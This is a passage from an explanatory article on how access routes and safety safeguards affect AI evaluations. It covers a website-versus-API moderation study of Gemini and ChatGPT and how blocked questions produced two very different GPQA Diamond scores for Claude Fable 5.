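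Such monitoring could still miss a fault like Anthropic's first one. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, only about six of the 800 would be affected. Because follow-up requests tended to stay on the same server, a monitor that started on a correct server might never have reached a wrong one.

### The same model on a website and through an API

Most outside tests use an API because it is easy to automate, but most people use a website or an app. *Dual Standards* compared website and API answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. The researchers sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to each company's website and API, and asked human raters and two AI judges which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or filtered. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge rated as more moderated on the website and how many on the API. In the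 remaining pairs, the judges saw no difference or reached no decision.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The paper's summary describes GPT-4o's figures as the share of answers that were moderated, but they are the share of pairs in which one answer was stricter than the other. The human raters, GPT-4o and Claude all found the websites stricter more often than the APIs, though the human raters saw hardly any difference and GPT-4o's results could be due to chance. Chance could not explain Claude's results, but its verdicts on ChatGPT's moderation matched the human raters' only 14% of the time. A separate classifier, which judged each answer alone, rated Gemini's API stricter than its website.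 The study is therefore weak evidence that companies moderate their websites more heavily.

In one comparison, ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter on the website. The researchers collected only one answer per prompt from each website and API, so they could not measure how much answers from the same source vary. But random variation is very unlikely to explain such large and consistent differences. A developer who tests only the API could therefore miss that answers on the website have become too wordy or too brief.

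### Fable 5's two scores on one test

Safeguards can change a product's score even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 scores of both 93.18% (second place) and 55.56% (94th place) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The higher score includes Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions, while the lower one counts those questions as wrong. The 55.56% therefore covers the whole test, not just the questions the safeguards blocked.

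If both scores come from the same answers, the gap between them means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. If it got 93% of the blocked questions right, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the test, and Fable 5 answered about 93% of the rest correctly. On those assumptions, the low score reflects how often the safeguards intervened and is almost no evidence of how well Fable 5 understands science.

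On Vals AI's overall index, counting blocked questions as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index covers many kinds of work, and the safeguards rarely triggered in most of them. Someone who looked only at the index would not have known that the product worked very differently for a chemist than for an accountant.

Testers can also leave out the blocked tasks, as long as they do so for every model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, did this. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without interference. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Including the tasks that Opus 4.8 had partly or wholly taken over lowered Fable 5's pass rate to 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The first comparison is better for judging the model, and the second is better for choosing a product.

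How users accessed the model determined which GPQA score was closer to their experience. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, so a student asking these questions would usually have received a correct answer. A developer using the API without switching on the substitute would have received refusals for about two in five questions.
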